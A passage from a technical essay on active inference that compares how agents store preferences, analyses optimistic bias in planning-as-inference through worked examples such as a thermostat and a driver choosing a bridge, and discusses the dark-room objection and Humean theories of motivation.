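The soft targets caused trouble for the same reason that the thermostat turned down the heater. Actions in this grid have definite results, so an agent that knows the grid forecasts a single square with certainty at each step. Such a forecast cannot match a preference spread over several squares, and good and bad plans ended up with similar risks.

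Without intermediate targets, the agent had trouble because risk can be lower when it doesn't know where a plan leads than when it knows the plan leads to a wrong square. Suppose C gives the corner a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If the agent is certain that a plan leads to a wrong square, the risk at that step is 4.61. If it gives every square a probability of one ninth, the risk is only 1.91. Even the best route passes through three wrong squares before it reaches the corner, so its total risk is about 13.9, compared with about 7.6 for four steps of complete uncertainty.

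Torresan and colleagues saw this effect in their agents, which sometimes gave unfamiliar plans that fail a better score than familiar plans that succeed. The agents usually reached the corner anyway, because they added up probabilities across plans before choosing each action. A low risk therefore doesn't show that an agent expects to succeed. Here it could mean that the agent didn't know what would happen, which its flat forecast correctly represented.

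Misplaced scores of this kind also encouraged exploration. Agents without intermediate targets eventually found all six routes and learned more about what their actions do, while agents with hard intermediate targets settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents that explored more might cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

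Preferences can therefore affect an agent's forecasts through the experience it collects. In this experiment, hard intermediate targets left agents more uncertain about actions they had rarely tried. Wishful thinking would instead have made them expect those actions to lead to the corner.

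## Are the preferences part of the agent's model of the world?

Papers on active inference describe preferences in two ways. In some, the agent has an unbiased model of the world and a separate preference distribution to compare with its forecasts. In others, the agent has a single generative model that is biased towards what it wants. The equations can look almost the same, but only the first design guarantees that the agent has a forecast unaffected by its preferences.

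### One symbol for two distributions

Notation causes some of the trouble. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that the literature uses P(o) both for the agent's preference for an observation o and for the marginal probability of o, which is the probability the generative model assigns to o after summing over all hidden states.

In the first section, the thermostat calculated how likely the room was to be warm or cold by dividing 0.09 and 0.08 by 0.17, the marginal probability of the report "low". Suppose the owner wants "low" reports only 1% of the time. If P(low) stands for this preference, the same division gives 9 for warm and 8 for cold, which are too large to be probabilities. Also, if the thermostat learns that the room is cold, the marginal probability of "low" rises to 0.8, but the owner's preference stays at 0.01.

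Champion and colleagues replace the shared symbol with two distributions. The forecast distribution describes the future states and observations that the agent expects, as in the previous section. The target distribution describes those it wants to reach.

So far, this is the separate design. But the target must also specify how observations relate to states, and Champion and colleagues use the same observation model, A, for both the target and the forecast. The preferences therefore include part of the world model, and an agent that wants a particular state also wants the observations that A predicts for that state.

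### Four formulas for one score

The target borrows A because the proofs that connect different versions of expected free energy need it. Leaving novelty aside, the literature has four formulas:

| Formula | How it scores a plan |
|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Divergence of forecast states from preferred states, plus ambiguity |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | Divergence of forecast observations from preferred observations, plus ambiguity |
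| Information gain and pragmatic value | Minus what the observations would reveal about the state, minus the average log preference for them |
| Entropy and expected energy | Minus the entropy of the forecast states, minus the average log probability of the forecast outcomes under the target |

If the forecast and the target share A, Champion and colleagues show that

risk over observations + ambiguity = −information gain − pragmatic value ≤ risk over states + ambiguity = −entropy − expected energy

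The gap at the inequality is the average disagreement between forecast and target about what each observation reveals about the state.

Champion and colleagues count all four formulas as recovered when they define expected free energy by risk over observations. They reason that an agent that minimises an upper bound also minimises the score beneath it. This seems too generous, because the bound and the score can rank plans differently. Suppose the thermostat has a sensor that reports "fine" 70% of the time in a warm room and 30% of the time in a cold one, and its preference for a warm room is 0.9. One plan guarantees a warm room and another gives a 75% chance of one. Ambiguity is the same for both. Risk over states is 0.105 for the guarantee and 0.092 for the gamble, so minimising it selects the gamble. Risk over observations is 0.004 for the guarantee and 0.008 for the gamble, so minimising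 it selects the guarantee.

Defining expected free energy by risk over states has a published justification, which starts by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred distribution over states. The drawback here is that the two formulas that use preferred observations become lower bounds on expected free energy, and Champion and colleagues accept that minimising a lower bound doesn't minimise the quantity it bounds. They know of no justification for defining expected free energy by risk over observations.

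### Preferences that a noisy sensor rules out

With the cheap sensor, a preference of 0.9 for warm rooms implies a preference of only 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66 for "fine" reports. If the owner instead wants "fine" reports 90% of the time, the preferred probability c of a warm room must satisfy 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.9, which gives c = 1.5 and leaves −0.5 for a cold room. No distribution over states produces that frequency, because the sensor reports "fine" only 70% of the time even if the room is always warm. In Champion and colleagues' own example, the sensor probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the preference is 0.8, and the resulting "probabilities" are 2 and −1.

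Each column of A lists the observation probabilities for one state. In general, the allowed preferences over observations are the weighted averages of these columns. A perfect sensor therefore allows any preference, while a sensor with the same report probabilities in both rooms allows only one. In the previous section, sharpening the preference to 0.999 stopped the thermostat from rejecting a guaranteed warm room. With the cheap sensor, the thermostat can have a preference that sharp for warm rooms but not for "fine" reports.

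This is a strange restriction on what an agent can want, because someone can want a thermometer to read 20 degrees all the time, however unreliable it is. The restriction appears only because the preferences have to fit into one joint distribution with A, as if they were a small model of the world. It also lets learning change what the agent wants. If the agent discovers that its sensor is worse than it thought, A changes, and so does the preferred frequency of "fine" reports, even though the agent's preferences about the room itself have stayed the same.

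Champion and colleagues conclude that modellers must either choose preferences that fit A or give up the connection between the four formulas. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, in effect give up the connection. For preferences over states, their target keeps A, the probability of each observation given each state. For preferences over observations, it keeps the probability of each state given each observation. They treat the results as two cost functions, each with its own "biased" model. The conflict arises when a single target has to keep A and also match whatever preference over observations the modeller chooses.

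### A biased copy of the model

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) concluded in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that expected free energy is not just variational free energy applied to the future. The extension they consider more natural penalises a plan for how much the agent would learn from it. Subtracting the information gain from this extension gives expected free energy, so the agent's curiosity comes from how expected free energy is defined and not from free energy minimisation alone.

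They propose a different score, the free energy of the expected future:

KL(forecast of states and observations ‖ biased model of states and observations)

The agent learns an accurate model by interacting with the world, and uses it to perceive and to forecast. To plan, it makes a temporary copy of this model and biases the copy towards what it wants. It then acts to make its forecasts match the biased copy.

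For the thermostat with the cheap sensor, suppose the furnace gives an 80% chance of a warm room and the owner wants "fine" reports 90% of the time. The copy keeps what each report indicates about the room but changes how often each report occurs. It gives the room a 0.88 probability of being warm and has the sensor report "fine" in 93% of warm rooms and 70% of cold ones. This biases both the prior over states and the sensor probabilities, and allows the preference of 0.9, which Champion and colleagues' target could not represent. The 70% would be a serious mistake as a belief about the sensor, since the true figure for cold rooms is 30%, but the agent doesn't use the copy to interpret its sensor.

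Millidge and colleagues keep two models because an agent with only a biased one would have trouble working out where it is and what its actions would do, and it needs to know both to plan. They also note that the new score becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, because there is no use wanting the present observation to be different. The agent can therefore use one quantity for both perception and planning.

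Whether this agent really has two models is less clear. Millidge and colleagues say that another description would also fit, with one unbiased model and a simple distribution over desired states and observations. In the thermostat example, the agent needs to store only its accurate model and the number 0.9, because it can calculate the copy from them whenever it plans. The divergence between the forecast and the copy is 0.28, which is exactly the risk over observations. Here the "biased generative model" is a step in a calculation, and the agent could skip it by comparing the forecast reports with the wanted ones. (The score therefore leaves out expected free energy's penalty for ambiguity.)

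Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, built agents that use this score. They describe active inference as maximising the evidence for a biased generative model, but restrict the bias to observations. Their agents treat reward as an observation, like the neural-network agent in the previous section, and store the preferred rewards in a separate distribution.

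One test of the 2020 agent was the mountain car problem. The 2009 agent had reached its parking place by expecting forces that didn't exist. The 2020 agent learned how the car actually moves, tried almost the whole range of positions and speeds, and reached the goal in its first episode. In another test, a maze with no rewards, it covered much more ground than an agent that moved at random. An agent of this design can learn and explore without any preferred outcome, which would be hard to arrange if the goal were part of its expectations about forces.

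### Multiplying the goal into the model

Generalised free energy, which Thomas Parr and Friston proposed in 2019, comes closer to a single model. In Millidge and colleagues' account, it uses one generative model with accurate and biased parts:

probability of the state × probability of the observation in that state × preference for the observation

The first two factors are accurate, and the preference is an extra factor. For the thermostat with the furnace running, the products are 0.504 for warm and "fine", 0.054 for cold and "fine", 0.024 for warm and "low", and 0.014 for cold and "low". They add up to 0.596, so they are not a joint distribution, which has to add up to one.

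Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, raise this objection to a related proposal that also multiplies the preferences into the model. More broadly, they argue that active inference has to merge an agent's model and its desired distribution into a single "reference function", and that neither probability theory nor the free energy formalism determines how. In their grid-world simulations, agents that merged the two in different ways behaved very differently.

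They also make sense of the product using control as inference, which adds a true-or-false variable for success. The 0.9 becomes the probability that a "fine" report counts as success, and 0.596 becomes the overall probability of success. The model is then a proper joint distribution again, and it doesn't include a belief that "fine" reports are common. The agent chooses its actions by assuming that it will succeed, though that assumption can distort its forecasts while it plans.

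Most active inference agents instead use expected free energy to weight their plans, as in the previous section. Ordinary variational inference fits an adjustable distribution q to a fixed reference function. Gottwald and Braun object that the reference here depends on expected free energy, which is itself calculated from q. Adjusting q therefore changes the reference too, and it is no longer clear what the minimisation achieves.

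Active inference papers mostly avoid this problem by having the agent first estimate the states that would follow each action, using its model without the preferences, and only then use expected free energy to choose an action. Gottwald and Braun call this a design choice that the mathematics doesn't require. It is a good choice if the aim is accurate forecasts, and it is why the thermostat still forecast 80% after its owner reversed the preference. But it means that perception and action minimise different quantities, which weakens the claim that a single principle explains both.

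### Planning with preference and epistemic priors

De Vries and colleagues tried to restore the single quantity in 2025, with a theorem but no simulations. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, published a revised version under the same title, with experiments. They keep the agent's predictive model of observations, states, plans and unknown parameters as it is. They then multiply it by a preference prior over states and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

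- a factor for each plan, which grows with the entropy of the states that the plan could lead to;
- a factor for each sequence of states, which shrinks as its observations become harder to predict;
- a factor for each combination of states and observations, which grows with how much it would teach the agent about the unknown parameters.

Each factor is the exponential of the quantity described, with a minus sign in the exponent for the unpredictability of observations. These quantities correspond to parts of expected free energy.

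Their Proposition 1 concerns the variational free energy of a distribution q, measured against this whole product. It assumes that q consists of a distribution over plans, a distribution over states for each plan, and a distribution over observations and parameters for each sequence of states. With the epistemic priors above, the variational free energy equals

average expected free energy of the plans + KL(q ‖ predictive model) + constant

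The KL term, called complexity, penalises q for moving away from the predictive model.

This shows that planning by expected free energy can take the form of minimising a single variational free energy, though with the complexity term added. It doesn't show that an agent has to have these priors, which Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed so that the sum would come out this way. Someone who wanted a different score could look for different factors, so Gottwald and Braun's complaint about arbitrary merging still applies.

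Their complaint about the moving reference also applies, because the epistemic priors depend on q. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a fixed-point problem, in which the best q must be the best fit to priors it helps define. They report that standard optimisation converged reliably in all their test environments, which is reassuring in practice but doesn't show which procedure is right.

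A thermostat with a perfect sensor forecasts an 80% chance of a warm room and has a preference of 0.9 for one. Minimising average expected free energy plus complexity gives a q with an 86% chance of a warm room. If the procedure instead holds the epistemic priors fixed while it fits q, and then recalculates them, the chance is 97%. Neither number is the agent's forecast, because the agent has to use its predictive model to predict what the furnace will do, and that model still gives 80%.

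The experiments show that the epistemic priors affect behaviour. In a T-shaped maze, where a cue revealed which arm held the reward, the agent with these priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Agents using either of two objectives without the priors never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. In a second maze, where movements could fail at random, the agent with the priors succeeded every time, while the others succeeded in 0% and 17% of episodes. In a larger grid with a key and a locked door, one of the agents without the priors did just as well, succeeding in 89% of episodes. All these agents had a predictive model and a preference prior, so the comparison tests the value of seeking information, not where to store a goal.

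Nuijten and colleagues reserve the name "generative model" for the part that predicts how the future will unfold. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025) had already used nearly the same construction in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, but they included the goal priors in what they called a "standard biased generative model". Since Nuijten is the first author of both papers, the difference in terminology suggests that part of the dispute is about words.

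Nuijten and Lukashchuk also move the epistemic priors out of the model. They show that ordinary variational free energy plus some entropy corrections gives the same objective, and that a single prior can replace two of the three epistemic priors. So the agent's curiosity can appear either in its model or in the quantity it minimises, without changing what it does. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a factor belongs to the agent's model of the world.

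### Getting a forecast without the goal

A more useful question than what counts as part of the model is whether someone can remove the goal and still have a working forecast. The designs differ on this:

| Design | Where the goal is | What learning updates | Source of a forecast without preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn prediction | In the model's own expectations | The same expectations, unless the designer fixes them | None |
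| Separate preference distribution | In C | A and B | A and B |
| Generalised free energy | In an extra factor for observations | The accurate factors | The accurate factors, without the extra one |
| Free energy of the expected future | In the preferences that bias a temporary copy | The accurate model | The accurate model |
| Preference and epistemic priors | In a preference factor for states | The predictive model | The predictive model, but not q |

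However, if C covers states and the agent derives its preferred observations from A, learning about the sensor changes those preferences too. The third column also assumes that the agent learns from its observations without using the preference factor. Nuijten and colleagues' agents work this way, updating their estimates of the present state and the unknown parameters before they plan.

All the designs except the stubborn prediction write the goal as a separate factor, so someone who knows the factors can leave it out. But a system might store only the product of the factors. For example, dividing the four numbers from the generalised free energy example by 0.596 gives an ordinary joint distribution, in which the room is warm 89% of the time and the sensor reports "fine" in 95% of warm rooms and 79% of cold ones. An agent with no preferences could hold the same distribution because it was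 wrong about the room and the sensor. No one could tell from the four numbers alone whether they came from that mistake or from an accurate model multiplied by a preference for "fine" reports.

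## When does writing a goal into the model distort the agent's forecasts?

An agent can have an accurate model of the world, store its goal separately, and still make biased forecasts if it combines the two before forecasting. The best-known way to combine them is planning as inference, in which the agent assumes it has already succeeded and infers which actions probably led to that. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains active inference as a whole this way.

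The method is attractive because it lets general-purpose software for probabilistic inference do the planning. But when the agent supposes that it will succeed, this changes the probability of everything that could have contributed to success, including events the agent doesn't control.

### Supposing that the plan worked

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a true-or-false variable to the model for each time step. It is true, meaning that the step went well, with probability exp(reward). (Rewards have to be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them takes care of that.) The agent then treats all these variables as true and applies Bayes' rule. The probability of a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, becomes proportional to

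probability under the model × exp(total reward)

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that preferences proportional to exp(reward) play the same role in active inference. Multiplying them into the model therefore has the same effect as assuming that the agent succeeds.

This works well if every action has a definite result. The starting state and the actions then determine the whole trajectory, and the trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable. Problems arise when results depend partly on chance.

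Suppose a driver can take the main road, which always makes them an hour late, or a bridge, which is open with probability 0.4. An open bridge means no delay, and a shut one means a delay of five hours. If each hour costs 1, the expected reward is −1 for the main road and −3 for the bridge, so the driver should take the main road. Now let the driver start with no leaning towards either route and suppose success:

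| Trajectory | Probability under the model | exp(reward) | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.477 |
| Bridge, open | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.518 |
| Bridge, shut | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The bridge now has a total probability of 0.523, so the driver takes it. The last two rows show why. Given success, the probability that a driver who took the bridge found it open is 0.518/0.523, or about 0.99, compared with 0.40 in the model.

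The 0.99 is the correct probability that the bridge was open, given that the driver took it and things went well. But the driver has to choose a route before knowing the outcome, and that choice doesn't affect whether the bridge is open. Planning with these hindsight probabilities is a mistake known as optimistic inference.

The size of the possible loss has little effect on such a driver's choice. Averaging exp(reward) gives the bridge a weight of 0.404, against 0.368 for the main road, and nearly all of the 0.404 comes from the case where the bridge is open. If a shut bridge lost the driver 500 hours, its weight would still be 0.400 and the driver would still take it. The driver prefers the bridge whenever it has more than a 36% chance of being open, whereas a driver maximising expected reward would prefer it only above 80%.

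Levine describes the error as letting the agent control chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty, a KL divergence, that grows as the agent departs from the true probabilities. Moving the bridge's chance of being open from 0.40 to 0.99 adds a penalty of 0.86 but cuts the expected delay from 3 hours to 0.05. The total is 0.91, compared with 1 for the main road, so the bridge looks better under this calculation.

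The same thing happens with facts that are already settled, because assuming success also changes the probabilities of the starting state. If a repair crew might have shut the bridge last night, a driver who plans to cross it becomes 99% sure that they didn't.

### A good choice can hide a bad forecast

The driver's optimism depends on the units of reward. Recording the delays in units of two hours halves every reward, and the weights become 0.449 for the bridge and 0.607 for the main road. The driver now makes the right choice, but the probability that the bridge is open, given that the driver takes it and succeeds, is still 0.89. So making the right choice here doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

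Every such change of unit multiplies the rewards by some number λ. In this example, the driver switches to the bridge when λ passes about 0.9. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (2023) uses a multiplier of this kind and recovers the ordinary expected cost only as the multiplier approaches zero. The controller in *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) adjusts its own multiplier, which rises as the average cost falls, so the controller becomes more inclined to take risks as its performance improves.

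### Holding chance at the model's probabilities

Levine's correction is to infer the actions but leave the transition probabilities as the model has them. The agent looks for the distribution over trajectories that best matches the one given success, but it may adjust only its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The transition probabilities are then the same on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. What remains to be maximised is

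expected reward + entropy of the policy

The driver now values the bridge at −3 and the main road at −1. Because of the entropy term, the driver takes the main road 88% of the time and the bridge 12%, instead of always taking the better route. The forecast for the bridge stays at 0.40.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference and gives the same remedy. Levine admits that fixing the transitions by hand is a little unsatisfying, since the approach was attractive because it left everything to inference. He then shows that the fix is a standard technique, structured variational inference, in which the modeller limits the distributions that the answer can come from. The modeller still has to supply that limit, because Bayes' rule treats actions and chance events alike and doesn't identify which of them the agent controls.

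Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids this distortion by inferring only the policy. The method weights each policy by exp(expected reward) and simulates chance events without assuming success. This works because it averages over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, whereas methods that assume success average afterwards.

For the driver, Tolpin's method also gives 88% and 12%. The two corrections can differ when an agent returns to the same state. In one of Tolpin's examples, one action earns nothing and may return the agent to the start, while the other earns 1 and ends the episode. Tolpin's method gives the useless action a probability of 27%, however likely the return is. With a 90% chance of return, the objective with the entropy term gives that action 78%, because every return brings another bonus for acting at random. Levine's correction removes the error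 about luck, but an agent that uses it can still behave strangely.

### Planning as its own type of inference

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, put them into one framework. In each case the agent chooses a distribution q over states and actions to maximise

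average log probability of the transitions + λ · expected reward + entropy term

Only the entropy term differs. Leaving out the part for the first state, the main types are:

| Type of inference | What it evaluates | Entropy term for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All sequences of states and actions together | Entropy of the action and next state, given the present state |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | The single most probable sequence of states and actions | Zero |
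| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions, averaged over states | The marginal term minus the entropy of the action |
| Planning | The best policy | Entropy of the next state, given the present state and action |

They added the planning row. Marginal inference gives credit for uncertainty about the agent's own actions, which an agent about to choose doesn't need. Marginal MAP removes that credit but fixes the agent's actions in advance, so the agent can't plan on reacting to what happens.

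If the world is deterministic and the agent knows where it is, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same best value. A transition the model rules out has a log probability of minus infinity, so no finite reward can offset it, and q has to follow the model. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the usual types of inference suit planning only when there is little randomness.

They tested this on 5,000 small random problems with four time steps and a single reward at the end. When the outcomes of actions were highly random, their approximate planning method chose better actions than exact versions of the other types of inference. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the approximation then reduced performance more than using the wrong type of inference did.

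Another test shows what goes wrong with fixed sequences. An agent could be in any of six locations and had seven time steps to finish at a goal. It had a knob with settings from 0 to 5. At 5, each move took the agent where that move directed, but the right move depended on the agent's current location. At 0, any move led to the goal. Turning the knob, or acting while already at the goal, moved the agent to another location at random. Finishing at the goal gave a reward of 1 with the knob at 5 and 0.33 at any lower setting.

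The planning agent left the knob at 5, waited, and jumped to the goal at the last step, earning 1. An agent using marginal MAP spent its first five actions turning the knob down to 0, and earned 0.33. A perfect MAP agent would average about 0.13, by the researchers' calculation. The marginal MAP agent's error was to underestimate its own ability to respond, rather than to rely on luck, even though it made a new plan at every step.

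They also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each and 30 simulations of each problem. In four domains, randomness was below 5% of its maximum, and planning inference was about as good as the best existing methods. In the other two, randomness averaged 18% and 23% of its maximum, and planning inference clearly beat a strong marginal MAP planner. None of the domains reached the levels of randomness at which planning inference had dominated in the random problems.

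These results are good evidence that planning needs its own entropy term. They don't show that the term cures optimism. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues rewrite their planning objective as

expected reward − (1/λ) · KL(transitions in q ‖ transitions in the model)

This is the same trade-off as in the driver example. At λ = 1, the penalty for assuming good luck is the same as before, and the driver still takes the bridge. As λ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so q has to keep the model's probabilities and the objective becomes ordinary expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues say explicitly that a positive λ means seeking risk, and they set it close to zero in the competition problems.

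### A maze with a safe way out

Nuijten and colleagues adapted the knob problem for their paper on epistemic priors, the extra factors that make an agent seek information. Their maze has five ordinary locations, two of which could be the goal. Which one is the goal is hidden from the agent, but a cue location reveals it. The knob runs from 0 to 4. Moves always work at 4, but at lower settings they can fail and drop the agent into a safe location that it can't leave.

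Finishing at the correct goal with the knob at 4 earns 1, and finishing at any other ordinary location with the knob at 4 costs 1. The safe location earns 0.33. An agent that finishes elsewhere with the knob turned down loses 0.33. Each agent played 200 episodes of at most five steps:

| Agent | Reached the correct goal | Ended in the safe location | Visited the cue | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
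| Preference and epistemic priors | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Sophisticated inference | 94% | 6% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Standard expected free energy | 61% | 21% | 66% | 0.56 |
| Preference with the planning entropy term | 17% | 64% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Preference alone (marginal inference) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.33 |

The standard agent scores fixed sequences of actions, and no fixed sequence can include "go where the cue points". It therefore undervalues the cue and often skips it. An agent using sophisticated inference and the agent with epistemic priors both allow for how they will react later.

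The maze is a poor test of optimistic inference because the agent most prone to the error always took the safe option. This may be because marginal inference gives credit to an action for every continuation that ends well, and every continuation from the safe location ends well.

The agent with the planning term reached neither the correct goal nor the safe location in about 19% of episodes, and its mean reward implies that it received a reward of −1 in nearly all of those. So it guessed at the goal in roughly a third of episodes and was right about half the time. A guess between the two goals has an expected reward of zero, less than the safe location's 0.33. But if the preferences are exponentials of these rewards, the guess has the higher average weight, 1.54 against 1.39. The guessing fits the optimism that remains at λ = 1, but it could also come from the numerical optimisation, since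 this agent's success rate changed with the learning rate.

The planning term helped much more clearly in the grid with a key and a locked door, where it raised success from 4% to 89%. Moves in that grid don't fail at random, so the term can't have helped by correcting optimism about whether moves would succeed.

### Which objectives are exposed

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) combine the two lines of work. They argue that proper planning by expected free energy needs both the planning correction and the entropy corrections that can replace the epistemic priors. They point out that without the planning correction, q can concentrate on lucky outcomes that the policy couldn't bring about. In three grid worlds, agents with both kinds of correction did better than agents that lacked either.

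They also write that adding the planning correction to free energy turns the objective into expected reward. That is true if the transition probabilities in q equal the model's. If the optimisation can change them, the driver's example gives a different result. The costs below use preferences of exp(reward), with lower costs better:

| Objective | Can q change the transitions? | Probability in q that the bridge is open | Cost of the bridge | Cost of the main road |
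|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy with preferences multiplied in | Yes | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |
| The same, with the planning correction | Yes | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |
| The same, with both kinds of correction | Yes | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Free energy with the planning correction | No | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| Standard expected free energy | No | 0.40 | 2.33 | 1 |

Whether a goal distorts the agent's forecasts depends more on whether it can affect the transition probabilities than on which entropy terms the objective contains. In standard expected free energy, sophisticated inference and the neural-network planners described earlier, the agent applies the goal only after making the forecast, so the goal can't change it. These agents can still choose a gamble, but the goal doesn't make them misjudge its odds.

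Generalised free energy can bias the agent's forecasts when the agent infers states and actions together from a product that includes its preferences. The construction with epistemic priors can do the same, unless the designer also fixes the transition probabilities in q to the model's values. The bias disappears if each action has a certain outcome and the agent knows what state it is in. It shrinks as the rewards get smaller relative to the penalty for expecting lucky outcomes.

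An exposed agent still has its original model, in which the bridge has a 40% chance of being open. If the agent uses q only to choose an action, and updates its beliefs from the original model when it reaches the bridge, the optimism affects only that decision. If it also learns from q, as though the imagined successes had happened, the model can become too optimistic as well.

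## Can predictions without desires explain why an agent acts?

When someone picks up an umbrella, the usual explanation is that they believe it will rain and want to stay dry. Philosophers call this kind of explanation the Humean theory of motivation, after David Hume. In Junker and colleagues' version, explaining an action requires both a belief and a desire, desires can't be reduced to beliefs, and only desires can motivate. "Desire" here covers any attitude in favour of something, including the judgement that an action would be reasonable or kind.

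The stubborn-prediction version of active inference does not include desires as separate states, so it conflicts with this view. Philosophers mostly discuss it as part of "predictive processing", a wider family of theories in which the brain works by reducing prediction error. Defenders of the stubborn-prediction version can still accept that people remove some mismatches by changing their minds and others by changing the world. But they have to explain when people do one rather than the other, without relying on what those people want.

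### Why leave a dark room?

A dark, quiet room is about as predictable as a place can be, so why would an agent whose only aim is to minimise surprise ever leave it? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

The physicist answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its surroundings. Suppose there are eight sights outside the room, all equally frequent, and the agent's model assigns a probability of about 0.124 to each sight and 0.01 to darkness. The agent's average surprise is 2.09 outside and 4.61 in the room, even though nothing in the room changes. An agent built to expect a varied world therefore reduces its surprise by leaving. Animals adapted to caves have different models, so they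 stay in the dark.

The information theorist objects that a principle that depends so heavily on the model rules out very little. He imagines several camera robots at a football match, all minimising surprise, that see a pink blob in the corner of the image. One calculates probabilities from the image's own statistics, finds the blob unsurprising and does nothing. Another has a model of football and the real world, recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. The physicist replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy for its environment. The philosopher doubts that this singles out one model, since many different animals do well in the same wood.

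Hunger need not make the agent leave the room, because hunger can be predicted too. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) quotes the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that his hunger in the room would be easy to predict, because he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. The agent will leave only if its model keeps treating hunger or darkness as surprising, however long it lasts. An agent that learned from experience would get used to the room. If the agent in the example treats its model as a record of 100 observations, one of them dark, after 1,000 more dark observations it gives darkness a probability of 0.91, and the surprise of the room falls to 0.09.

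Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that an agent's model has to be optimistic. An animal forages during a famine because it still expects adequate glucose. Seth, Millidge and two colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that an agent that minimises surprise over the long term will explore, because what it learns now makes later observations easier to predict. Their argument relies on expected free energy, whose information-seeking term they say arises naturally from the mathematics. But three of the four had argued in another paper that year that this term comes from how expected free energy is defined.

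Curiosity also doesn't seem to explain everything people do outside dark rooms. They replay songs they know by heart, and terminally ill people take trips they have always wanted to take. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail.

### Has desire moved into the prior?

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the room so that it meets every bodily need. An agent that expected only to stay within livable limits would be content there, but most people wouldn't be. Defenders can add expectations about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone argue that these count as optimistic only because the agent wants what it expects. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while someone else would predict a feast.

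This argument isn't decisive, because a theorist can write the expected glucose level as a number, and the mechanism will act to maintain that level without representing it as desirable. "Optimistic" is then only the theorist's description. The more serious difficulty is that the expectation stays the same during a famine, when all the evidence goes against it. The animal looks for food to make the expectation true, just as the shopper in Anscombe's example goes back for butter to match the list. So the reply explains why the animal leaves the room by giving one of its expectations the role of a desire.

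The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about someone who reaches for a pizza because they, in effect, hallucinate that they are already reaching for it. Unless another part of the mind selects these hallucinations, it would be a miraculous coincidence that they are mostly about pleasant and useful things.

Defenders could accept all this and say that they have discovered what desires are, much as chemists discovered what water is. That would contradict the Humean claim that desires can't be reduced to beliefs, but it would keep a distinction between expectations that change in response to evidence and expectations that don't. In a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) rejects the dark room objection because surprise is always relative to a model. Lundh also holds that prescriptions can't be reduced to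 descriptions, so one can accept the reply to the dark room objection and still think that agents have values as well as beliefs.

Sun and Firestone also worry that the reply is empty. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised because it would fit any behaviour. "We dance because we predict that we won't stay still" seems no better. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that "we give to charity because we want to" is just as circular. They are right that both explanations can be empty, but either becomes informative when there is evidence for the desire or prediction apart from the action it is supposed to explain.

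Van de Cruys and colleagues offer some evidence that optimistic expectations matter. The placebo response varies with how confident people are of relief, and depressed people seem to be more realistic and less motivated. A Humean can accept both findings, since people who expect to fail have less reason to try, whatever they want. Van de Cruys and colleagues also say their theory makes testable predictions once someone has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations. But these expectations are about the states the organism "should inhabit", so a list of them would also be a list of goals.

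### The contaminated water

In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argued that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He sharpened the objection with a dilemma about learning in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021).

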